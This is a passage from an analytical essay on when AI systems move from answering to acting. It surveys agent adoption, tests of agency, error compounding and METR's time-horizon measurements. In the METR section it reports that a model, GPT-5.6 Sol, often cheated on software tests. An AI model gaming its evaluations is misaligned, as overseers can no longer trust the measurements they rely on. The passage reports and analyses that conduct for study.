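The larger difficulty is that Branwen counts so many things as actions. His examples include a network choosing which part of a picture to examine and how many steps of calculation to perform. These choices don't affect anything outside the computer, and neither did AlphaGo's self-play. A company could accept the whole argument, train a model by trial and error in simulated environments, and still sell it only as an adviser that displays its answers.

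That adviser would stay below the execution threshold, although rewarding it for results might have taken it past the goal threshold. So the argument from learning gives companies a strong reason to *train* systems as agents and a weaker one to let them spend customers' money. The argument is stronger where knowledge comes only from trying things in the world, as in much of chemistry.

### How many companies use agents?

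*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, carried out in May and June 2026. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a task, so an ordinary chatbot would not count.

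Other surveys give figures from 15% to 89%, depending on the question. A November 2026 study by PYMNTS, a trade publication, found that 89% of large American companies used agentic AI. Yet 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. An agent that can only read a directory barely acts, because reading changes nothing outside the system. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy Genpact had agents in production, but 20% used them broadly and consistently. Inc. Russia reports that about 15% of 501 executives told the consultancy Deloitte that their companies coordinated several agents on a large scale.

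Answers to the stricter questions fall between 15% and 40%. McKinsey, Genpact and Deloitte sell AI-related advice or services, so they have some interest in making adoption look widespread but unfinished.

Programming is well ahead of other work. Amplifying (2026), which tracks public activity on GitHub, counted 7,700 pull requests a week with Claude Code's marker in September 2025 and 514,000 a week by mid-August 2026. A later edition gives 1.9 million for the week of 23 November, but it repeats the August figures for several competing products, so the new number should be treated with some caution. These figures count proposed changes, many of which a project's owners may reject.

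Anthropic's share of AI-written code also seems unusually high. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. A study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American developers put on GitHub. Both figures are older than Anthropic's 80%, and the gap may have narrowed since.

### Is the change inevitable?

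Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute the move from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". They argue that real tasks require a system to change its plans when circumstances change, and that customers want results more than advice. For example, few people want excellent advice on which share to hold for a few microseconds, but many would like a machine that makes them money. They cite Branwen for this example and restate his argument without adding independent evidence for it.

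Branwen writes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Aviation shows how long such limits can last. Branwen doubts that human pilots still make flying safer, since he attributes most airline accidents to human error, but airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit because regulators require it.

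Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that by the time governments understand the danger, agents may have become so valuable that "you can't stop it". He was arguing for caution before that happens, which assumes the outcome is still open.

Incentives and choices are also less opposed than Grey and Segerie suggest, because incentives work through people's decisions. A developer decides to add the refund function, and a shop decides to switch it on. Programmers who use Claude Code make a similar decision when they choose whether to approve its actions one by one, the default, or let it continue automatically. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic study, use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among experienced ones. That looks like the drift towards less checking that Branwen predicted.

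The same notes report that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was gradual, with no jump when new models came out, which suggests that users had been allowing the models less freedom than the models could handle. Anthropic found that the longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and suggested that this was because new users had arrived and others had returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. People apparently give an agent more or less freedom depending on the job.

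Competition is the strongest reason to expect agents to spread. If those who hold back lose out to rivals, individual choices don't matter much, as Vinge argued about automation in general. But the figures for 2026 show little sign of such losses. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI of any kind had contributed to their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before, even though many more large companies were scaling up agents. About 20% said that running costs were limiting their use of AI. A company that waited a year has probably lost little so far, although early adopters could still gain an advantage later. Developers could also choose other designs, such as Drexler's bounded services and Bengio's Scientist AI, if these turn out to be competitive.

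Programming may also be a poor guide to other work. A developer can undo a commit, automated tests catch many errors within minutes, and a colleague can review a change before it reaches customers. Few of these protections exist for a bank transfer to a fraudster, and none exist for surgery. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at Salesforce, which sells agents, told Scientific American that he would "feel very hesitant" to trust them with legal sentencing.

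Agents will therefore probably continue to spread quickly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Elsewhere, the outcome depends more on law, liability and how much risk buyers will accept. Someone at the shop with the broken lamp has to choose how much its software can refund without approval, and might allow £40 but require an employee to approve £4,000.

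## By what tests is a system counted as acting?

The lamp shop's model requests £40 and £4,000 refunds in the same way, but only the larger one needs an employee's approval. Depending on the test, the system acts in both cases, only in the £40 case, or in neither. Some researchers look at what an output changes, some at how a system would respond if its circumstances changed, and some at which components the system has. Others avoid a single verdict and score systems on several scales.

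### What an output changes

Rashid's *From Recommender to Actor* (2026) gives four criteria for when advice becomes an act: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. Rashid rephrases them as questions in *When the Machine Starts to Act*. Can the system affect anything beyond itself? Does it decide how to do the task, instead of carrying out an exact order? Would its results be hard to reverse? Is anything important at stake, such as someone's rights or an organisation's money?

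Only causal efficacy corresponds to the execution threshold. Autonomy, as Rashid uses the word, partly corresponds to the goal threshold. Irreversibility and moral salience describe the consequences, so they can change while the system stays the same. For example, a thermostat that does little harm in a living room could ruin vaccines overnight if it controlled their refrigerator.

Neither the paper's abstract nor Rashid's plain-language account states that each of the four criteria is necessary, or what to conclude about a system that meets only three. Their wording suggests that a system must meet all four. The abstract describes a threshold "based on" the criteria, and Rashid concludes that if the answer to the questions is yes, people are dealing with "delegated executable authority".

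Suppose a booking agent charges a customer's card for a ticket that the airline will refund in full. If irreversibility is necessary, the agent has not performed an act in Rashid's sense, even though the money has left the account. Rashid recommends that developers build in ways to interrupt and reverse what a system does. On the strict reading, adding an undo button would change a system that acts into one that only advises, although the software would do the same things until someone pressed the button. It makes more sense to treat causal efficacy as necessary and the other three as reasons for stronger safeguards.

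Rashid's test works best when applied to one output at a time, because the same program can both give advice and act. Rashid ran an agent called OpenClaw on a virtual machine, where it sent links to inexpensive restaurants, which counted as advice, and changed system settings, which counted as action.

### Whether a system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their smallest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it aimed with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that aims right reaches the cheese with probability:

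pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Aiming left succeeds the other 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese aims right. The experimenter then changes one of the two numbers and lets the mouse learn about the change.

| Situation | Success if the mouse aims right | Success if it aims left |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 30% | 70% |
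| Ice usually reverses the mouse's direction (p = 0.25) | 30% | 70% |

After either change, a real mouse would learn to aim left. In the last row, it would aim left in order to slide right. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do just as well at first, but it would keep turning right after either change, so it is not an agent.

The mouse has to know about the change. If someone secretly moves the cheese during one trial, the mouse will still head to the right, and this doesn't count against its being an agent. The formal version of the test separates changes the mouse knows about from changes it doesn't. It represents the mouse's choice, position and reward as variables, and adds a variable for the rule that governs each. If changing the rule for the cheese changes the rule for the mouse's choice, the choice is a decision and the cheese is part of its objective. Kenton and colleagues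 prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can identify decisions and objectives from such experiments without anyone labelling the agents in advance. Researchers still have to pick the variables and be able to measure and change them.

The test avoids a problem with definitions based only on what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues argue that a rival definition, which counts a system as an agent if an objective gives a compact description of its behaviour, could wrongly include a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. An observer could describe the rock as perfectly optimising the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

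By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different program in a different environment, but the finished program no longer learns.

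Language models' parameters are also fixed after training, yet *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) credits them with "contextual" adaptation because they adjust their responses to earlier parts of a conversation. Researchers could therefore test a booking agent in plain English. Suppose an airline changes its purchase function so that it only holds a seat for 24 hours, and a notice of the change appears in the text the agent reads. The agent has adapted to the change in what its action does if it goes on to make a separate payment, but not if it calls the function as before and reports that it has bought the ticket.

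The result also depends on what people include in the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to pursue that goal. Observers who agree on how a thermostat works can still reach different verdicts, because they can draw its boundary in several places and describe its goal in several ways. Observers of the lamp shop's system could likewise count the model alone or include the program around it. The tests are still useful, but anyone who reports a verdict should specify what they counted as the system.

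### Which components a system has

A third approach is to list the properties a system must have. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three in 2004, which *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* explains. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state, and adaptive if it can change the rules by which it does so. A spam filter that revises its rules whenever a user rescues a message from the junk folder would seem to qualify. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) consider the absence of goals from this list an important omission, because people usually build software for a purpose, and they add goal-guided behaviour as a fourth condition.

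Bommarito and colleagues treat a goal, perception and action as basic requirements. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use this scheme and explain its two stages. A system that meets all three requirements has "minimal agency", and one that lacks any one of them is non-agentic. A full agentic system must also work in repeated cycles, change its behaviour in response to feedback and have a defined stopping condition. A thermostat has minimal agency, since it aims at a temperature, measures the room and switches the heater. The lamp shop's program probably meets all six conditions, since it also repeats its loop, uses the result of each request and stops after 20 rounds at most.

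The stopping condition is an odd requirement. If a developer deleted the 20-round limit, the program would be harder to control, yet by this definition it would no longer be a full agentic system. A stopping condition is a good feature in an agent, but its absence shouldn't count as evidence that a system isn't an agent.

Liu and colleagues also relax the requirement for action. Their framework includes "knowledge assistants", which find and summarise information and may have no way to act on their environment. These need only a goal and perception to count as minimally agentic. A chatbot that only recommends flights could therefore be non-agentic under the original scheme but minimally agentic under their adaptation of it.

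*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira 2026) proposes that a system is an agent only if it has five elements, each at least in part, however capable it is. It must perceive its situation and have intent, meaning something it is committed to. It must also weigh what matters at the moment and why, which the paper calls "affective-conative inference". Constraint must limit what the system may do, and feedback must revise the other elements in light of what happens. Agency above this minimum comes in degrees. It is complete only when all five elements are fully present and the system can also decide whether, when and how to act, and leaves a record of what it did.

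Ferreira focuses mainly on what he calls the activation problem. An assistant might notice a critical warning at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It may understand all three and still interrupt at the wrong time or mention the least important one first. Most current agents wait for a request, so they don't have to decide whether to act. A system that acts only when asked can still meet Ferreira's minimum, but it lacks much of what he thinks a personal assistant needs.

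A thermostat probably fails Ferreira's test because it has one target and never weighs it against another. A flight-recommending chatbot might pass, since none of the five elements requires access to a booking system. However, the phrase "at least in part" leaves a lot to judgement. For example, a chatbot that suggests an aisle seat after a customer mentions a bad knee may or may not be weighing what matters. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether two people applying the test would agree.

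### Scales

Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 paper each use four scales instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The table illustrates these scales with systems that book travel.

| Scale | What it measures | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification (Chan and colleagues) | How far a system can reach a goal without being told how | Buys the exact seat requested | Gets a customer to Rome by Friday |
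| Directness of impact (Chan and colleagues) | How far it affects the world without a person in between | Lists fares | Charges the card |
| Goal-directedness (Chan and colleagues) | How far it behaves as if built to achieve a particular objective | Lists flights in the order the airline supplies | Searches for the lowest total fare |
| Long-term planning (Chan and colleagues) | How far its decisions depend on one another or look ahead | Treats each flight separately | Picks an outbound flight that leaves a cheap return available |
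| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Capacity to act without outside direction or control | Waits for an instruction at each step | Completes the trip alone |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Ability to perceive and causally affect an environment | Reads timetables | Buys, changes and cancels tickets |
| Goal complexity (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Capacity to form or pursue complicated goals | Finds the cheapest seat | Balances cost against three travellers' calendars |
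| Generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Range of tasks and settings it can handle | Books flights only | Also prepares accounts and writes software |

The two sets overlap, but only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure generality, so only their scales separate a travel program from a general assistant that does the same booking. Chan and colleagues measure how much a person leaves unspecified, which helps explain why a vague request can be riskier than a detailed one. They chose characteristics that tend to increase agency, particularly in combination, but set no total score at which a system becomes an agent.

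Other authors also test for initiative. Wissuchek and Zschech describe a spectrum from passive systems that respond only to direct input, through systems that anticipate what users need, to agents that operate independently. Their example of an agentic system is GitHub Copilot, which monitors a developer's work and generates code as that work changes. Copilot's original autocomplete left the developer to accept or ignore each suggestion. A system can therefore show a lot of initiative and still rely on a person to act on its outputs.

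### The tests applied to four systems

The next table compares a thermostat with three systems that handle the flight to Rome. The first is a chatbot that recommends a flight, the second books a flight after the customer approves its choice, and the third books without asking for approval. The ticket is non-refundable. "Effects" requires a system to meet all four of Rashid's criteria, "adaptation" is Kenton and colleagues' test, "components" is Bommarito and colleagues' scheme, and "degrees" uses Chan and colleagues' scales. The thermostat's result under "adaptation" is Kenton and colleagues' own, and all the other results are inferences from the published criteria.

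| System | Effects | Adaptation | Components | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: it doesn't choose its means | No alone, yes together with its designers | Minimal agency | Direct impact, otherwise very low |
| Chatbot that recommends a flight | No: the customer has to buy the ticket | Yes, if it changes its advice when the effects of that advice change | Non-agentic | Little direct impact, moderate underspecification |
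| Agent that books after approval | Unclear: approval may count as a precise instruction | Probably yes | Agentic, if it also iterates, adapts and stops | Moderate direct impact, high underspecification |
| Agent that books unattended | Yes | Probably yes | Agentic, if it also iterates, adapts and stops | Direct impact, high underspecification |

A thermostat has minimal agency under the components test because its goal, sensor and switch don't have to be flexible. Rashid's test requires some flexibility in how the system chooses its means, while Kenton and colleagues' test requires some in what the system would do if those means stopped working.

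The chatbot gets a possible "yes" for adaptation even though it can't buy anything, because the test depends on whether a system selects outputs for their consequences, regardless of who carries them out. The oracle that causes a bank run does this if training rewards it for the accuracy of its public forecasts, since it would announce a different number if depositors reacted differently. An oracle rewarded only for answers that nobody reads would give the same forecast however depositors reacted, so by this test it isn't trying to influence them. Under Rashid's test, both oracles would count as advisers.

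Requiring the customer's approval doesn't change whether the agent counts as acting under the adaptation test or the components test. An agent that can find a way around a fully booked flight can still do so if the customer has to approve the purchase. Under Rashid's test, the answer may depend on what the customer does. If she compares the fares and tells the agent which one to buy, its last step follows a precise instruction. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, the agent has effectively chosen the flight.

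The tests suit different purposes. A bank deciding where to require human approval needs a test of effects, because approval affects whether money moves. A laboratory that wants to know whether an agent will look for a way around a blocked website needs a test of adaptation. None of the four tests shows whether a system could operate without people, as Roden's independent agency requires, or whether it could prevail against them.

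### Do present systems act at all?

Some scholars think all of these tests are too generous. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision that could have gone differently, and responsibility. He regards AI systems as complex tools because, he argues, they receive their purposes from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers deliberately add. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* similarly reserves agency for entities whose intentional mental states can cause their behavior. It accepts that current systems can determine how to reach a goal, but holds that the goal still comes from a designer, producer or programmer.

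Some of Rehak's requirements are easier to test than others. Researchers can investigate whether a system represents its situation internally, but it may be impossible to establish whether it makes conscious decisions. Determinism is a weak reason to deny agency. Many philosophers think people could act freely even if physical laws determined everything they did, and adding a random number generator to a program does not obviously bring it closer to agency.

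In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that present AI lacks even basic agency, though they do not make consciousness a requirement for it. Their example of basic agency is a bacterium, which moves towards nutrients and away from harmful substances and continually adjusts itself to stay alive. They argue that AI systems work within pre-programmed objectives, and that systems such as ChatGPT do not adapt dynamically to new contexts and cannot learn from experience in real time.

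The claim about adaptation is too strong, because an agent can read an error message and try another method, even though its parameters stay the same and it may repeat the mistake in its next conversation. The argument about objectives also needs more support. A bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal, since natural selection shaped it to behave that way, much as training shapes a model. Formosa and colleagues could best answer that the bacterium has something at stake, because it dies if it fails, while nothing happens to a booking agent if its customer misses the plane.

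Much of this dispute is about two kinds of autonomy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* distinguishes autonomy in means (the ability to work out how to reach a given goal) from autonomy in ends (the ability to generate one's own goals). A flight-booking system can have a good deal of autonomy in means and none in ends. People who disagree about whether it is an agent may still agree completely about what it will do when a flight is full.

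Floridi takes a position between the two. According to Formosa and colleagues, he described language models in 2023 as "agency without intelligence", because they respond to prompts mechanically and without understanding. Formosa and colleagues cite him in support, although he attributes agency to the models and they deny it. Floridi's view also reverses the order that Good and Vinge assumed, in which action follows from intelligence. If he is right, "when intelligence becomes action" is a misleading description of language models, since they can complete tasks without intelligence in his sense. On Good's definition, which depends only on intellectual performance, they have plenty of intelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether intelligence requires understanding.

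Writers usually answer those who deny that AI acts by saying that risk depends on behaviour. An agent that mistakenly buys 1,000 non-refundable tickets costs its owner the same whether or not it has intentions. Wissuchek and Zschech explicitly assess systems by what they do, without requiring mental states. Liu and colleagues go further in their risk framework, where they classify each system's agency to inform the user but leave the classification out of the risk calculation. Full authority to execute transactions is enough by itself to put a system in their highest risk tier.

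This reply justifies safeguards, but what happens inside a system still matters, because people can observe its behaviour only in situations they have tried. An agent that has bought the right ticket 500 times might be pursuing the customer's actual aim or something that has so far coincided with it, such as getting a confirmation email. The two aims would lead to different behaviour if the airline began sending confirmations before taking payment. Experiments like Kenton and colleagues' can help tell them apart without settling whether the agent is conscious.

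A system's behaviour also doesn't settle who is responsible for what it does. Rehak worries that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that program, buy and deploy them. That is a real danger, but Chan and colleagues avoid it while still using the word. A customer whose agent buys a ticket for the wrong day can still ask the company that sold the agent for a refund, even if everyone agrees that the agent made the purchase.

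## Is the passage from answering to acting sharp or gradual?

On Chan and colleagues' scales, acting is a matter of degree, while Vinge imagined models that stayed catatonic until one of them suddenly woke up. Both descriptions could fit the same system, because "sudden" can refer to its ability, to calendar time or to its consequences. Suppose an airline spends three years developing a booking agent. The share of trips it books correctly might rise a little with each version. Customers might go from ignoring the agent to using it every week within a few months, once it fails rarely enough to be worth the trouble. And the agent's mistakes might start to cost money on the day the airline lets it charge cards.

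Grey and Segerie allow for both patterns. In a diagram they call illustrative, severe risks either build up over a long period or emerge suddenly, depending on how AI develops.

### How steady gains can look sudden

Errors compound over a long task, which helps explain why Auto-GPT mostly failed. If an agent gets each step right with probability s, independently of the other steps, and can't repair mistakes, it completes an n-step task with probability s^n. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to calculate the length of task that the agent completes half the time, which is ln(0.5) / ln(s).

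| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

From the top row to the bottom, success per step rises by less than five percentage points, but the agent goes from almost always failing the 100-step task to usually completing it. Someone who tested it only on single steps would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

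Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong, and its developers halve that rate every four months. Its chance of completing a 100-step task starts at 0.6% and rises to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86% over the next 20 months. A manager who tries it in month 4 sees it fail 92 times out of 100 and gives up. If the manager tries again a year later, it succeeds 73 times out of 100. It will seem to have learned to act in the meantime, even though its error rate has been halving every four months throughout.

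Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning, and the models had all the information they needed. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models also made mistakes more often as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to include more or fewer wrong totals. Models made more new mistakes when their earlier answers contained more errors. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering did.

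The same paper also contains a result closer to a real jump in ability. When models had to add up many words within a single answer, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than about six without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. The task is artificial and the models date from 2025, but the results show that a new training method can raise an ability abruptly, even when the gains from making models larger are steady.

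Researchers argued about sudden abilities before agents were common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic tests, models of many sizes scored close to zero, while somewhat larger ones did well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a correct five-digit answer, a model that gets 60% of digits right scores about 8%, and one that gets 90% right scores about 59%. Giving credit for each correct digit makes the same improvement look gradual.

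Schaeffer and colleagues were right that such a jump need not reflect a sudden change in the model. For actions, though, all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A payment to an account number with four correct digits out of five doesn't reach the right person, so the sender has good reason to care about the steep curve. The gradual curve is more useful for predicting when the steep one will rise.

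### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how agents' abilities change over time. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has too few valid attempts and uses an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

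log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which this curve passes through 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person.

The first five rows below are METR's figures up to February 2026, as listed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

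| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | between 11.3 and more than 270 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. Growth probably sped up during that period. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts it at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).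 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies partly on a report in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons still double roughly every 3.6 months. If this second-hand account is correct, the slowdown had not come when the article appeared.

The horizon has doubled steadily, with no obvious break in the series, but steady doubling feels sudden when counted in hours. The horizon grew by 36 minutes in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, and by nine hours in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

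The recent values are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs tasks too hard for a model in order to measure it, and only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol's figure spans such a wide range because the model often cheated, and the horizon estimate depends on how METR (2026) scores those attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and it considers none of the estimates robust. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five difficult tasks chosen to show whether the model would speed up AI research.

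The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and compared that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that appears to jump from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may have improved only slightly.

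All these figures are for self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR compares these tasks to work given to a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges the overall quality of their work rather than using automatic tests. A 12-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent could replace someone for a day and a half.

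### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's curve shows that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two, since a 50% chance of completing one day's work means only a 25% chance of completing two.

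If the idea is right, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's results for three models on its original suite. tdo (2025) posted the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform* when METR released them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
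| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Ord knew only the first of these results and thought it close enough to 0.32, given the noise. The other two are much further away. If the risk were constant, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. A hobbyist who doesn't mind running an agent twice could have seen a large improvement, but a company that needs four successes in five would have noticed almost no change.

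The same figures allow a rough calculation of how long agents take to go from 50% to 80% success on a task. This is not a published estimate, and it assumes that both horizons double every four months. A task that takes a person 289 minutes starts at 50% success and reaches 80% when the 80% horizon has grown from 27 to 289 minutes. That takes log₂(289/27), or about 3.4, doublings, which is about 14 months.

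With GPT-5's ratio, the answer would be about 10 months, and with a constant risk, about six and a half. Ord also gives a figure of 14 months, but he used a seven-month doubling time and a ratio of a quarter. On any of these assumptions, there would be many months when a company's agents of this kind succeed more often than they fail but still fail too often to work unsupervised.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if k is less than 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. That value would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is close to GPT-5's result.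 Humans had a k of about 0.37. Because Claude Opus 4.5 had a wide gap between its two horizons, Ord had expected its k to be closer to the human value, and he was puzzled when it wasn't.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves like these can't show whether risk falls during a task, because they combine easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on the easy half of its tasks and ten minutes on the hard half. Its risk is constant within every task, but its overall 50% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon about 7, a ratio of 0.16. Almost all the long tasks it completes are easy ones, so its risk appears to fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility himself in a 2025 footnote. A low ratio therefore rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but the risk could still be constant within each one.

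Tasks differ a great deal. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the attempts were independent.

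Zhao uses these repeated attempts to separate the two explanations. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for an agent with a 50% success rate, it would succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If it could always do half of the tasks and never the other half, it would succeed twice in a row on half of them. The real figure lies in between, and under Zhao's model its position indicates whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results suggest that it rises. On the newer suite of tasks, the conclusion depends on whether METR timed people or estimated how long they would take.

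Zhao points out that these results rest on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues came close to this with their experiment on running totals. The error rate rose for models that answered directly, partly because of their earlier mistakes, but reasoning models were not affected by their own earlier mistakes.

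Because tasks differ, agents can improve gradually on average but abruptly on the one task a particular user needs. The 14-month estimate is for an average over many tasks. An airline that cares about one kind of booking may find that one version of an agent never manages it and the next version always does.

### Why access creates a step

METR gives agents the tools its tasks require, so its figures show what agents can do when someone lets them act. Someone must separately decide whether to let them act, and that decision is the best reason to draw a sharp line between answering and acting.

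In the shop with the broken lamps, the model reads complaints on Monday and suggests refunds, which an employee makes. On Tuesday the developers connect the model to the payment company, and it makes the refunds itself. Suppose it handles 1,000 complaints a day and chooses a wrong refund of £40 in 2% of them. A careful employee could catch all 20 mistakes on Monday, but from Tuesday they cost the shop £800 a day. Gradual improvement in the model can't explain the difference, because its parameters, time horizon and error rate are the same on both days.

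The model's ability still determines how big the step from answering to acting is. If the shop had connected a weaker model that was wrong in 20% of cases, the first day would have cost £8,000, and the shop would probably have disconnected it by evening. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but the shop may trust it with larger sums and more kinds of work.

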